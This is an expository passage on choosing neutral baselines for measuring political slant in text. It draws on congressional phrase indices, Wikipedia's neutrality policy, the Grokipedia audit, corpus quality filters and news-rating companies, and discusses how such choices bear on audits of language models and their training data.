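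The center of congressional speech need not match ordinary prose. In 2005, Congress as a whole said "estate tax" 0.6 times for every "death tax", and Democrats alone said it 5.6 times. The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax", and the Washington Post used it 13.7 times as often. By this measure, the Washington Times was left of Congress and the Post was left of the Democrats. The likely reason is that "estate tax" is the name in the tax code, while the tax's opponents coined "death tax", so reporters who used the legal term sounded like Democrats.

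Party strategy can move the midpoint without any change in the text under study. In 2005 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when discussing Social Security reform. If both parties and every newspaper had said "private accounts" until then, a newspaper that kept the term after Republicans dropped it would appear to have moved left.

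Elections move the midpoint too, because they change who is speaking. Nyhan calls the political centre "a moving target" because, by Groseclose and Milyo's standard, an outlet would have to change its citations after a big congressional election to stay unbiased. There may also be few legislators near the centre. In 1999, only three of the 100 senators had ADA scores between 33 and 67. When that happens, a small change in seats can move the median a long way, which is why Groseclose and Milyo preferred averages.

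A scale based on legislators' speech changes as the parties polarise. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, estimated how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech in Congress. The chance of guessing correctly was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Most of the recent increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", rather than from choosing different topics.

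If both parties move apart equally, the midpoint does not move, but a given score represents a larger difference in language than before. If only the Republicans change their vocabulary, the midpoint moves towards them and every unchanged text appears to drift left. This can affect training corpora because they contain documents from several decades, and the midpoint from one year's Congress is a poor baseline for most of them.

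### Partisan differences that arise by chance

Before they could measure polarisation, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had to solve the problem of finite-sample bias, which affects any comparison of vocabularies. The number of phrases a politician could say is enormous compared with the amount politicians actually say, so many phrases come mostly from one party by chance. A simple calculation counts all of these phrases as partisan.

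In an extreme hypothetical case, two parties each draw 1,000 phrases at random from the same list of a million. The parties have no partisan differences, so a listener could guess a speaker's party with only 50% accuracy. But the two samples will share only about one phrase on average, so someone who treated them as the parties' true vocabularies would conclude that almost every phrase identifies the speaker's party with certainty.

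Gentzkow and colleagues use two corrections. One leaves out each speaker in turn, estimates from everyone else which phrases are partisan, and applies those estimates to the speaker left out. A chance association between phrase and party in the other speakers' words should not recur systematically in that speaker's. The other correction, which they prefer, is a lasso-type penalty that shrinks the estimated party difference for each phrase and sets it to zero unless the evidence is strong enough. To check the results, they shuffled the party labels among speakers. A sound measure should find almost no partisanship in the shuffled data, and theirs found very little.

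Without the correction, partisanship in Congress appears no higher today than in the past. The corrected estimates are low and fairly steady for more than a century, then rise sharply after the 1994 election.

A phrase that enters the partisan list by chance mostly adds noise to the slant score of an unrelated training corpus. The problem is worse when a researcher reports how far apart two sets of text are, such as two small post-training sets, because chance differences always increase the measured distance.

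### Scoring the language of chatbots

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, applied the phrase method to language models. It covers 20 chatbots, six base models (which have had pretraining but no post-training) and two models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that Rozado and others had trained to lean left and right. The chatbots include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

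Rozado took congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022 and ranked two-word phrases by chi-squared. To remove jargon that only legislators use, he kept only phrases among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of New York Times articles. He also dropped the 100 most common. This left 1,000 phrases for each party. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican phrases include "southern border", "job creators" and "government spending".

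Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, or 5,160 texts in all. Rozado compared how often the partisan phrases occurred in this output and in each party's remarks. He used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are, which is zero when they are identical:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

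A negative score means the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. All 20 chatbots had negative scores. The base models' scores were also negative, but much closer to zero. LeftwingGPT scored as strongly Democratic, and RightwingGPT as only slightly Republican.

The result for RightwingGPT is a reason to doubt the scale's zero point. Rozado suggests that Republican legislators may use less common language. "Health insurance" and "domestic violence" are ordinary terms that a writer of any politics may need, while "balanced budget" and "marine corps" come up less often. He considers this explanation speculative because it is hard to establish what everyday language is. He also allows that LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme model.

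The prompts may skew the scores in the same direction. A typical one asks how the United States could refine its policies on some topic. The natural answer is a list of government actions, written in the formal prose of a policy paper, and such a list may resemble the speeches of whichever party proposes more programmes. Scoring policy papers from conservative think tanks would test this. If they also scored as Democratic, the zero point would be in the wrong place for this genre.

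Rozado tested the method on human writing, using a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with the outlet ratings of AllSides, a company that labels news sources as left, centre or right. The check is not fully independent, because AllSides considers Groseclose's findings when it rates outlets. More importantly, the correlation supports the method's ordering of texts from left to right but not its use of zero as the centre, since the correlation would still be 0.80 if every outlet's score moved the same distance to the left.

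The gap between chatbots and base models is a safer measure, because a misplaced zero affects both groups equally. But base models often write incoherently, which Rozado notes may hide some of their slant. His other methods also provide evidence about the direction of the slant. For example, chatbots wrote more warmly about left-of-centre public figures, which a formal style would not easily explain. The chatbots he tested probably did lean left of the American centre, but the phrase scores don't reliably show how far.

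Comparing models with legislators' votes gives a different impression from comparing them with legislators' speech. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' preferences on bills with how members of Congress voted on them. Most models were relatively moderate, meaning that they agreed with the two parties more evenly than most members did. That standard is easy to meet because Congress has few moderates, and Groseclose and Milyo likewise found that all but one of their outlets fell between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The two kinds of comparison also give different results for particular models. xAI's Grok was among the most Democratic-leaning models when compared on votes, but a version of it was the second least biased chatbot in Rozado's combined ranking of four methods.

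### Reddit comments and politicians' tweets

Researchers still use congressional speech as a yardstick. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored about 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum to see whether ChatGPT's release had changed them. They built a new phrase list from the 2021 *Congressional Record*, whereas earlier studies, including Greenstein and Zhu's work on Wikipedia, had kept the list from 2005.

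The new list shows why an update was necessary and how quickly it may go out of date. It counts "gas prices" as Republican, whereas in 2005, when a Republican was president, "oil companies" and "budget deficit" were among the most Democratic phrases. Complaints about the economy tend to come from whichever party is out of power, so whether a driver's complaint about fuel prices is scored as conservative may depend on who is president.

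Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and Wang and colleagues treat zero as neutral. By this standard, 59.4% of the authors were neutral, although they wrote only 17.9% of the comments. An average of exactly zero most likely means that an author's comments contained none of the scored phrases, rather than that liberal and conservative phrases balanced out. The typical comment is only 34 words long, so even someone with strong views can easily score zero.

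This could affect the study's main result, that liberal authors' comments became more liberal after ChatGPT's release and conservative authors' more conservative. The change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also became longer. A longer comment is more likely to include a partisan phrase, so some authors' scores may have moved away from zero because they wrote longer comments. The researchers compared the study's scores with those from seven machine-learning classifiers and found positive but modest correlations.

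Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, replace the phrase list with a language model. They collected about 182,500 links to news articles that American politicians had tweeted and trained the model to predict from an article's text whether a Democrat or a Republican had shared it. On articles it had not seen, the model was right 82% of the time, averaged across the two parties. In a separate test, its accuracy was about 77% on outlets absent from the training data, compared with 83% when the same outlets could appear in both the training and test data. Part of the model's success may therefore come from recognising an outlet's style.

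Using politicians' tweets brings the training text closer to news than using their speeches does, because the model learns from the articles they share. But tweets don't provide a natural neutral point either. Democrats had shared 128,105 of the articles and Republicans 54,433, and the researchers gave the two groups equal total weight. That is sensible for training, but it also sets the midpoint. With the original proportions, the model would have labelled more articles as Democratic.

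Boxell and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of political articles from 2013, made by readers who couldn't see the outlet's name. The model matched these ratings better than a phrase-based classifier trained on the same articles did, and it put more than 70% of the clearly partisan articles in the correct half. Both tests rank articles against one another, so they show that the model sorts articles much as readers do, but articles that readers consider neutral could still score well to one side of the model's midpoint.

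## Encyclopedias as the neutral reference

A phrase index takes its zero point from the balance of speech in one Congress. An encyclopedia seems to offer a better one, because its editors aim to describe every subject neutrally. Wikipedia is the usual choice, partly for practical reasons. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, attribute its role in training language models to its scale, ease of use, permissive licence and goal of covering all human knowledge. It has about 65 million articles, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, developers get the text from Wikipedia's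 own downloads or, perhaps more often, inside larger collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

Size and licence make Wikipedia convenient. Its claim to neutrality rests on a written policy.

### What the policy asks for

Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View policy requires articles to represent, fairly and in proportion, "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources". *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) separates this into two requirements. The first is an impartial tone, which rules out stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions. The second is due weight, which gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public.

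Due weight is very different from an equal split. Suppose that 80% of what reliable sources publish about a carbon tax's effect on emissions concludes that the tax works. An article that gave each side half its space would break the policy. The policy doesn't set percentages, but an article that gave this view roughly 80% of its space, 30 points more than an equal split, would be in the spirit of it.

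The policy therefore sets a normative baseline but defines it relative to reliable sources. Articles are supposed to match those sources, so they inherit any slant the sources have. Editors may also use a biased source if it is reliable. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government publication, which may present only the official view but is good evidence of that view. Editors decide which sources are reliable, often case by case, so a critic can accept that an article fully follows the policy and still call it slanted.

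The wording has also changed. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, points out that in his 2002 draft he told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was correct. That is closer to a symmetric baseline than today's text, so part of his disagreement with Wikipedia is about which baseline it should have. The argument for proportional coverage is that it avoids false balance, such as giving flat-earthers half of the article on the Earth.

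Johnson and colleagues state that no "neutral" corpus exists to compare Wikipedia with. They suggest comparing it with news reports for recent events, textbooks for science and history, and other language editions for culturally specific subjects. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, objects that the foundation also controls research funding and access to internal data, so its guidance may influence which studies get done. The worry is reasonable, especially as the guidance makes any finding of slant easier to contest, but the guidance seems correct that no neutral corpus exists.

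### Wikipedia on the congressional scale

In *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, the economists Greenstein and Zhu (2012) scored Wikipedia with the 1,000 phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro had taken from the *Congressional Record*. Of the 70,668 articles on American politics as they stood in January 2011, 28,382 (40%) contained any of the phrases, and about two-fifths of those contained only one phrase. Negative scores are Democratic, positive scores are Republican, and zero means that the two parties' phrases, weighted by how partisan they are, cancel out.

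The average article scored −0.09. The yearly average rose from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. Greenstein and Zhu describe the recent articles as using the two parties' words almost equally, but they also note that such a score would match newspapers with a strong Democratic slant, such as the San Francisco Chronicle. Both descriptions can be right because American newspapers' scores lie close together, so −0.07 is near the centre of a scale based on Congress but well to the left among newspapers.

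Wikipedia's average slant moved closer to zero mainly because new articles arrived with the opposite slant, as Greenstein and Zhu report in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012). Revision explains little of this change, although many Wikipedia editors believe that articles become neutral as more people revise them. Of 12,902 articles with a measurable slant in both the first and last versions examined, only 9% switched sides. Wikipedia can therefore have an average near zero while many of its articles are slanted. In 2010 the mean distance from zero, ignoring direction, was still 0.21, three times the net slant. A researcher who uses the whole of Wikipedia as a reference benefits because opposite slants cancel out, but one who uses only its articles on a single issue may not.

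Some of the measured slant again comes from subject matter. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16, but "civil rights" is one of the most Democratic phrases on the list.

A second encyclopedia helps with this problem, since two articles on the same subject share the subject's vocabulary. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with articles on the same topics in the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*, collecting both sets on the same day in June 2012. Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so. The difference in slant was not significant in 19 of 23 subject categories. In the other four, Wikipedia was more Democratic than Britannica on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

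Wikipedia's articles were also longer, averaging 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, and 73% of them contained at least one partisan phrase, compared with 34% of Britannica's. Britannica's articles, like short Reddit comments, had less text in which such a phrase could appear. Per word, the result reversed, with Wikipedia leaning less to the left than Britannica and closer to neutral.

One result measures slant per article and the other measures it per word. A 4,000-word article with four Democratic phrases and two Republican ones has a larger surplus of Democratic phrases than a 1,000-word article with one Democratic phrase and no Republican ones, but the shorter article has twice the surplus per word. Someone who reads whole articles might care about the total. A language model trains on tokens, so the per-word figure is probably the better guide for training data, and by that measure the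 crowd did slightly better than the experts.

In the 2018 comparison, heavily revised Wikipedia articles were slightly closer to neutral. On average, articles with twice as many revisions were about 0.01 closer to zero, while articles twice as long were about 0.02 further from it. If these associations were causal, an article that doubled in length would need about four times as many revisions to stay equally neutral, and the average article already had 1,924.

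Greenstein and Zhu also checked whether the phrases reflected a choice of words. A copy editor found that 638 of the 1,000 had a real alternative, such as "estate tax" for "death tax", while others, such as "World Trade Organization", did not. The results held when they used only the 638. This makes the comparison between the encyclopedias fairly convincing, but the scale's zero point still depends on Congress, and the articles are now more than fourteen years old.

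### Sentiment towards public figures

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured slant using names instead of partisan phrases. He collected 1,628 politically aligned terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations, and found the paragraphs of English Wikipedia that mention them. He then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label samples of these mentions as negative, neutral or positive (−1, 0 or +1), aiming for 200 labels per term. Right-leaning US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news outlets all had more negative averages than their left-leaning counterparts, as did right-leaning prime ministers of Western countries. The difference was negligible for British MPs, and there was none for American think tanks.

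Rozado calls the overall tendency mild to moderate. He mostly used existing lists of names instead of choosing his own, and he repeated the analysis with a second sample of paragraphs. He also considered whether right-wing figures simply say angrier things, which Wikipedia then reports. He thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because he told the model to label how the text treats the person, not what the person says.

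The most detailed reply is Tilman Bayer's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* (2024), a review for The Signpost. Bayer takes the findings seriously but points out that Rozado didn't compare the model's labels with those of human raters. Rozado did check that words such as "compassion" and "corruption" were labeled as expected, but that is a much easier test. The published labels for one conservative think tank, the Yankee Institute, illustrate the problem. The model gave a positive label to a paragraph that merely lists someone's jobs, including one at the institute, and a negative label to a sentence reporting that a union had clashed with it. Neither passage has a partisan tone, and the labels seem to reflect whether the events described are pleasant.

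Bayer's second objection is that eight of the ten groups of people and organisations used to measure slant are American, while English Wikipedia has readers and editors all over the world. The results for the international group also fit a left-right account poorly. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison was about level with the most positive, although both led the same conservative party in Australia.

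Bayer's third objection is to the baseline. Rozado treats equal average sentiment toward left and right as neutral, but Wikipedia's policy is for articles to reflect reliable sources proportionately. If those sources report more scandals about one party's politicians, an article that follows them will too. Bayer compares this with Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, which is 97% male because the winners are. He concedes the obvious conservative reply that editors' choice of reliable sources may itself be biased.

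Rozado's results are therefore good evidence of a difference in sentiment but weak evidence about its cause. A better test would compare each article with the sources it cites, which is one of the few uses of sentiment analysis that Johnson and colleagues recommend. If an article were harsher on a politician than its sources, the editors would be responsible. If the sources were equally harsh, the next question would be how editors choose them.

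### Grokipedia against Wikipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on ministers and other members of government. They started with 9,752 people who served between 2016 and 2023, and matched them with V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties on issues such as immigration and the economy. After dropping people without adequate articles in both encyclopedias, they had 1,394 pairs of articles from 145 countries.

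Four language models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) each rated every article's stance towards its subject from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for fully neutral. Vlahos and colleagues chose models from different countries and with different reported leanings so that no single developer's outlook would decide the result.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Gap in points |
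|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than the other encyclopedia. But the ratings vary far more between judges than between encyclopedias. Claude rated Wikipedia neutral about a third of the time, while DeepSeek did so nine times in ten. The audit therefore ranks the two encyclopedias consistently but gives no usable figure for how neutral either one is.

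For the results by ideology, Vlahos and colleagues estimated how an article's rating changes when the politician's party is one standard deviation higher on a given scale, holding the other scales fixed. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Party's position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia minus Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing on the economy | +0.221 | −0.005* | −0.226 |
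| Supports LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 | +0.172 |
| Supports women's equality at work | −0.050 | +0.005* | +0.055 |
| Open to immigration | +0.026* | +0.036 | +0.010* |
| Committed to democratic pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038* | −0.081 |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.066 | −0.025* | +0.041* |

Grokipedia describes politicians of the economic right more favourably than Wikipedia does, and those whose parties support LGBT equality less favourably. The average differences are modest, with the largest about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. They don't form a simple left-right pattern, since Grokipedia is also more favourable to politicians from parties with a stronger commitment to democratic norms.

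The last column is the most reliable because it compares two articles about the same person. A minister's actual conduct, such as a fraud conviction, affects both scores in the subtraction, which avoids the main weakness of Rozado's study. Like any relative baseline, though, the subtraction doesn't locate the centre. On economics, the judges score Wikipedia almost exactly at zero and attribute the whole difference to Grokipedia, but that depends on where they place neutral. Studies that the audit cites find most leading models left of centre. If the judges rated an even-handed article about a right-wing politician as 0.11 too favourable, the two encyclopedias would actually be about equally slanted in opposite directions.

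### Judging both by Wikipedia's standard

The audit's instructions to the judges defined neutrality using a standard modelled on Wikipedia's own policy. Under this standard, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints in fair proportion, keeps an impartial tone, and neither exaggerates fringe views nor states contested claims as fact. Wikipedia's editors have spent more than two decades trying to meet this standard, so using it to compare Wikipedia with a rival is somewhat circular.

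Vlahos and colleagues chose the policy because it is a widely understood account of neutrality for encyclopedias and Grokipedia doesn't offer one of its own. They also repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition. The judges gave the same label 86% of the time, and 94% of the ratings kept the same direction (for, against or neutral). The researchers conclude that the definition did not produce their findings.

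That is probably right about the definition's wording, but the test is weaker than it looks. The second set of instructions still described a neutral article as having "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone throughout, so they kept part of the standard. The test also measured agreement between the two sets of ratings, but the gap in neutral ratings between the encyclopedias is more relevant. About 50 of the 800 repeated ratings changed direction, and in a sample of that size the average gap is about 37 ratings. Nearly all the changes would have to favour Grokipedia to close the gap, which is unlikely, but reporting the gap with and without the definition would have settled the question.

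Removing the definition can't undo the judges' training. Johnson and colleagues warn that almost every commercial model has trained on Wikipedia and is therefore a doubtful judge of it. A model may associate "neutral" encyclopedia prose with Wikipedia whether or not the prompt quotes the policy. Grok's verdict against Grokipedia is good evidence that a model doesn't automatically favour its own output, but all four judges may still share a preference for Wikipedia's style.

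The audit may be unfair to Wikipedia in one respect. The judges saw only the article, without its sources, so they could assess tone but had little basis for assessing due weight. When reliable sources are overwhelmingly critical of a minister, Wikipedia's policy requires a critical article, which a judge may well label as biased against the minister.

It is also unclear how well models apply the policy. In a study reported by The Signpost (2026), language models were 64% accurate at identifying Wikipedia edits that violated the policy, where guessing would score 50%. Judging a whole article may be easier than judging one edit, but Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their judges' ratings with human ratings.

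### Quality filters as hidden baselines

A different circularity can arise before anyone measures slant. Most of Common Crawl is poor training material, full of menus, advertisements and repeated legal notices, so developers filter it. One common method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages, and then keep the pages that resemble the good examples. Those examples act as a baseline, although the developer may not think of them as one.

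The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, worked in this way. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the good examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Unfiltered Common Crawl supplied the contrast. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and the developers kept the page if a random number from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s. The chance of keeping a page is then

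P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. The builders of *The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with α = 3 and kept 24% of pages. At that setting, a page that scores 0.9 has a 75% chance of staying in, a page that scores 0.5 has a 30% chance, and a page that scores 0 has a 12.5% chance.

An invented example shows how this can hide slant. Suppose web pages about a policy are evenly divided between two terms for it, one preferred by the left and one by the right, while Wikipedia uses the left's term 70% of the time. Measured against Wikipedia, the web leans 20 points to the right. Suppose also that pages with the left's term score 0.9, because they read more like Wikipedia, and pages with the right's term score 0.5. After filtering with α = 3, about 72% of the remaining pages use the left's term. The corpus has moved 22 points to the left, but a comparison with Wikipedia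 now shows a slant of only 2 points. A real filter uses thousands of words, so a single term would have a much smaller effect, but the error would be in the same direction.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The filter was more likely to rate newspapers as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after accounting for length and style. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. The scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary prizes.

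The experiment did not measure political slant, and student journalism is an unusual kind of text. Still, a filter with these preferences would change what a later audit of the corpus found, by increasing the share of pages about national politics and reducing the share of personal argument. It would also favour writing from cities and from places with more graduates, which in the United States tend to vote Democratic. It is unclear whether that produces a measurable lean, and the filter's other examples could matter as much as Wikipedia. In an open copy of WebText, the most common sources were news outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post.

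Later filters have used GPT-3's method with different examples. The Pile's builders used only pages popular on Reddit. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the filter for Google's 2022 model PaLM, which was based on Wikipedia, similar Reddit-linked pages and books. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, researchers tried Wikipedia alone, a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, and text in the form of instructions or questions and answers. Changing the examples may not remove Wikipedia's influence. Some filters now select pages for educational value, but the title of a paper on their pitfalls, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), raises the possibility that they favor pages written in Wikipedia's style instead.

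Anyone who compares a filtered corpus with Wikipedia therefore needs to know which examples the filter was built from. If Wikipedia was among them, a small difference partly measures how well the filter worked. Comparing the pages the filter kept with those it rejected on the same topic is more informative, and can reveal a lean that a comparison with Wikipedia would miss. Open corpora make this possible when their builders publish the filter or the rejected pages.

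## Wire services and news outlets rated as centrist

Wikipedia's editors aim for neutrality because a policy requires it, while news agencies, also called wire services, have a commercial reason. Agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters sell the same report to newspapers and broadcasters of every political leaning, and copy that plainly favoured one side would be hard to sell to the other. CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025), an article about companies that rate the news, traces objectivity in American journalism to the nineteenth century, when AP was founded, and calls it "a selling point in a crowded media market".

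This gives an agency a reason to avoid offending its clients, but it could do that without being neutral, by leaving out whatever they disagree about or by sharing assumptions that most editors hold. The incentive may also be weakening. AllSides' *Following the Money, the Associated Press Moves Left* (2025), an article from a right-leaning outlet, reports that AP once relied largely on dues from member newspapers and now relies increasingly on left-leaning charities. The commercial argument doesn't apply to government-controlled agencies such as China's Xinhua.

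In *It's All Relative* (2023), a model trained on Wikipedia to score bias was applied to different outlets' articles about the same stories. Reuters had the lowest average score of any outlet. But the Washington Examiner, which AllSides rates as leaning right, also scored low, and the paper attributes this to forms of bias that the model can't detect. A low score is therefore better evidence of restrained wording than of balance.

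### How an outlet gets a "centre" label

Many researchers instead rely on a rating company to decide which outlets are centrist, and three companies supply most of the labels. AllSides uses two main methods. In an editorial review, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right read an outlet's recent work and each give it a bias score. In a blind survey, ordinary Americans rate articles without knowing which outlet published them, and AllSides averages the results across political groups. According to CJR, few AllSides staff trained as journalists, and AP is one of the company's paying clients. AP's payments are a possible conflict of interest, although its ratings show little sign of favouritism.

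At Ad Fontes Media, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score each article, usually together on a video call. If their scores differ by more than eight points, they discuss the article and may revise their scores. All the analysts have degrees, and many have worked as journalists, teachers or librarians. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues explain in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (2024) that the positions of current US elected officials define the left-right axis. They warn that "middle" doesn't mean neutral, because an outlet can land there by taking centrist positions, mixing far-left and far-right arguments, or reporting plain facts.

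Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, the primary editor alone makes the final decision, after researchers, contractors and volunteers have gathered evidence. The score is a weighted average of four parts: the outlet's economic outlook (35%), its social outlook (35%), the balance of its news reporting (15%) and the bias of its editorials (15%). Because news reporting has such a low weight, an outlet with the most extreme possible score for news, −10, and zero on everything else would score −1.5 overall and still be labeled "Least Biased". Such an outlet is unlikely to exist, but a milder version could, and its news articles would be a poor baseline for other news articles.

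| | AllSides | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, left to right | −6 to +6 | −42 to +42 | −10 to +10 |
| Sample | 15 headlines and 7 articles in its newest method | At least 15 articles | At least 10 headlines and 5 stories |
| Name of the central label | Center (−0.99 to +0.99) | Middle | Least Biased (−1.9 to +1.9) |
| Rating of an agency | AP: Lean Left (−2.93) | AP: Middle (−2.24) | Reuters: Least Biased |

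The rating companies disagree about AP. Ad Fontes Media's *AP Bias and Reliability* puts it about a twentieth of the way from the centre to the left end of its scale, while AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) puts it about halfway. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but a researcher who builds a baseline from centre-rated outlets would include AP using Ad Fontes' ratings and exclude it using AllSides'.

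AllSides' own results for AP also vary. In September 2020 AllSides moved AP's politics section to Lean Left but still rated AP as Center overall. AllSides reports that a blind survey of 707 people in October 2024 gave AP a score of −3.72, and that another of 761 people two months later gave −2.03. The difference of 1.69 points is nearly as wide as the Center category.

Blind surveys and editorial reviews can also disagree about an outlet. In the December survey, participants put the conservative Washington Times almost exactly at the centre (0.04), while an editorial review placed it at 2.57. Participants also rated the technology magazine WIRED as Center, but AllSides then moved it to Left based on its own editorial reviews, which concentrated on political coverage. Someone who used only the blind survey would count both outlets as centrist.

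Raters agree much better on the order of outlets than on where the center is, so the order is more reliable than the zero point, as it is with phrase indices. In *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), two research assistants scored articles by hand, and their average scores for each outlet correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores and 0.95 with Ad Fontes Media's.

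### When a house rule changes the baseline

A news agency can also shift the baseline with a single decision about wording. In April 2013 the AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, stopped allowing "illegal immigrant". The new entry, quoted in CJR's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' or something else?* (2014), told writers to "use illegal only to refer to an action, not a person", except in essential quotations. AP's editors had already rejected "undocumented" as imprecise, according to Colford's *'Illegal immigrant' no more*, AP's announcement of the change. CJR's *No more 'illegal immigrants' in AP stories* (2013) nevertheless described the change as a victory for immigrants' rights groups.

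Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training corpus and AP copy both used "illegal immigrant" 40 times per million words before the change, and that AP's rate then fell to 4, all in quotations. The corpus would have a log ratio of zero against AP copy from 2012 and ln(40/4) = 2.30 against AP copy from 2014, so it would appear to lean far to the right even though its text hadn't changed. Comparing "illegal immigrant" with "undocumented immigrant" wouldn't help much, because AP now avoids both terms and the ratio would depend on whom its reporters quoted.

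Newsrooms that follow the Stylebook may change their wording when AP does, and comparing them with AP would then show no difference. CJR found in 2014 that newsrooms were moving away from the phrase but had not agreed on a replacement.

In 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". AP kept the old name, while acknowledging the new one, because its readers are international, and the White House restricted its reporters' access. AP adopted Trump's other change, from Denali to Mount McKinley, because the mountain is entirely in the United States. A phrase list that treated the new names as right-leaning would score AP's copy as left on the gulf and right on the mountain. Support for AP's access also crossed party lines. AllSides' *AP Blog Posts* notes that Fox News and Newsmax signed a letter protesting the restrictions.

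### Neutral summaries of 1,018 events

Centre-rated reports can also be used to test language models. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) used 1,018 political events from a dataset based on AllSides' website, each with one article from a left-rated, a centre-rated and a right-rated outlet. Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all since superseded) summarised the centre article after being told to be neutral and objective.

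The researchers then turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared each summary's embedding, v, with that of the left or right article, u, using cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A summary counts as leaning right if it is more similar to the right-rated article than to the left-rated one.

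Most summaries were about equally similar to the left's and the right's coverage. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right than the other models' were, by 0.003 compared with Qwen and 0.005 compared with GPT. These differences are statistically significant but tiny, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues also report that the summaries most similar to both sides tended to be closer to the right's coverage, but they conclude that the higher-quality summaries lean left, which makes this finding hard to use.

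Cosine similarity between two articles can also reflect non-political differences, such as length, the number of people quoted or the amount of background. If the left-rated article is a commentary and the right-rated one a straight report, a factual summary will probably be more similar to the right-rated one. Outlets also republish agency copy, so the right-rated article may sometimes be nearly identical to the centre-rated one.

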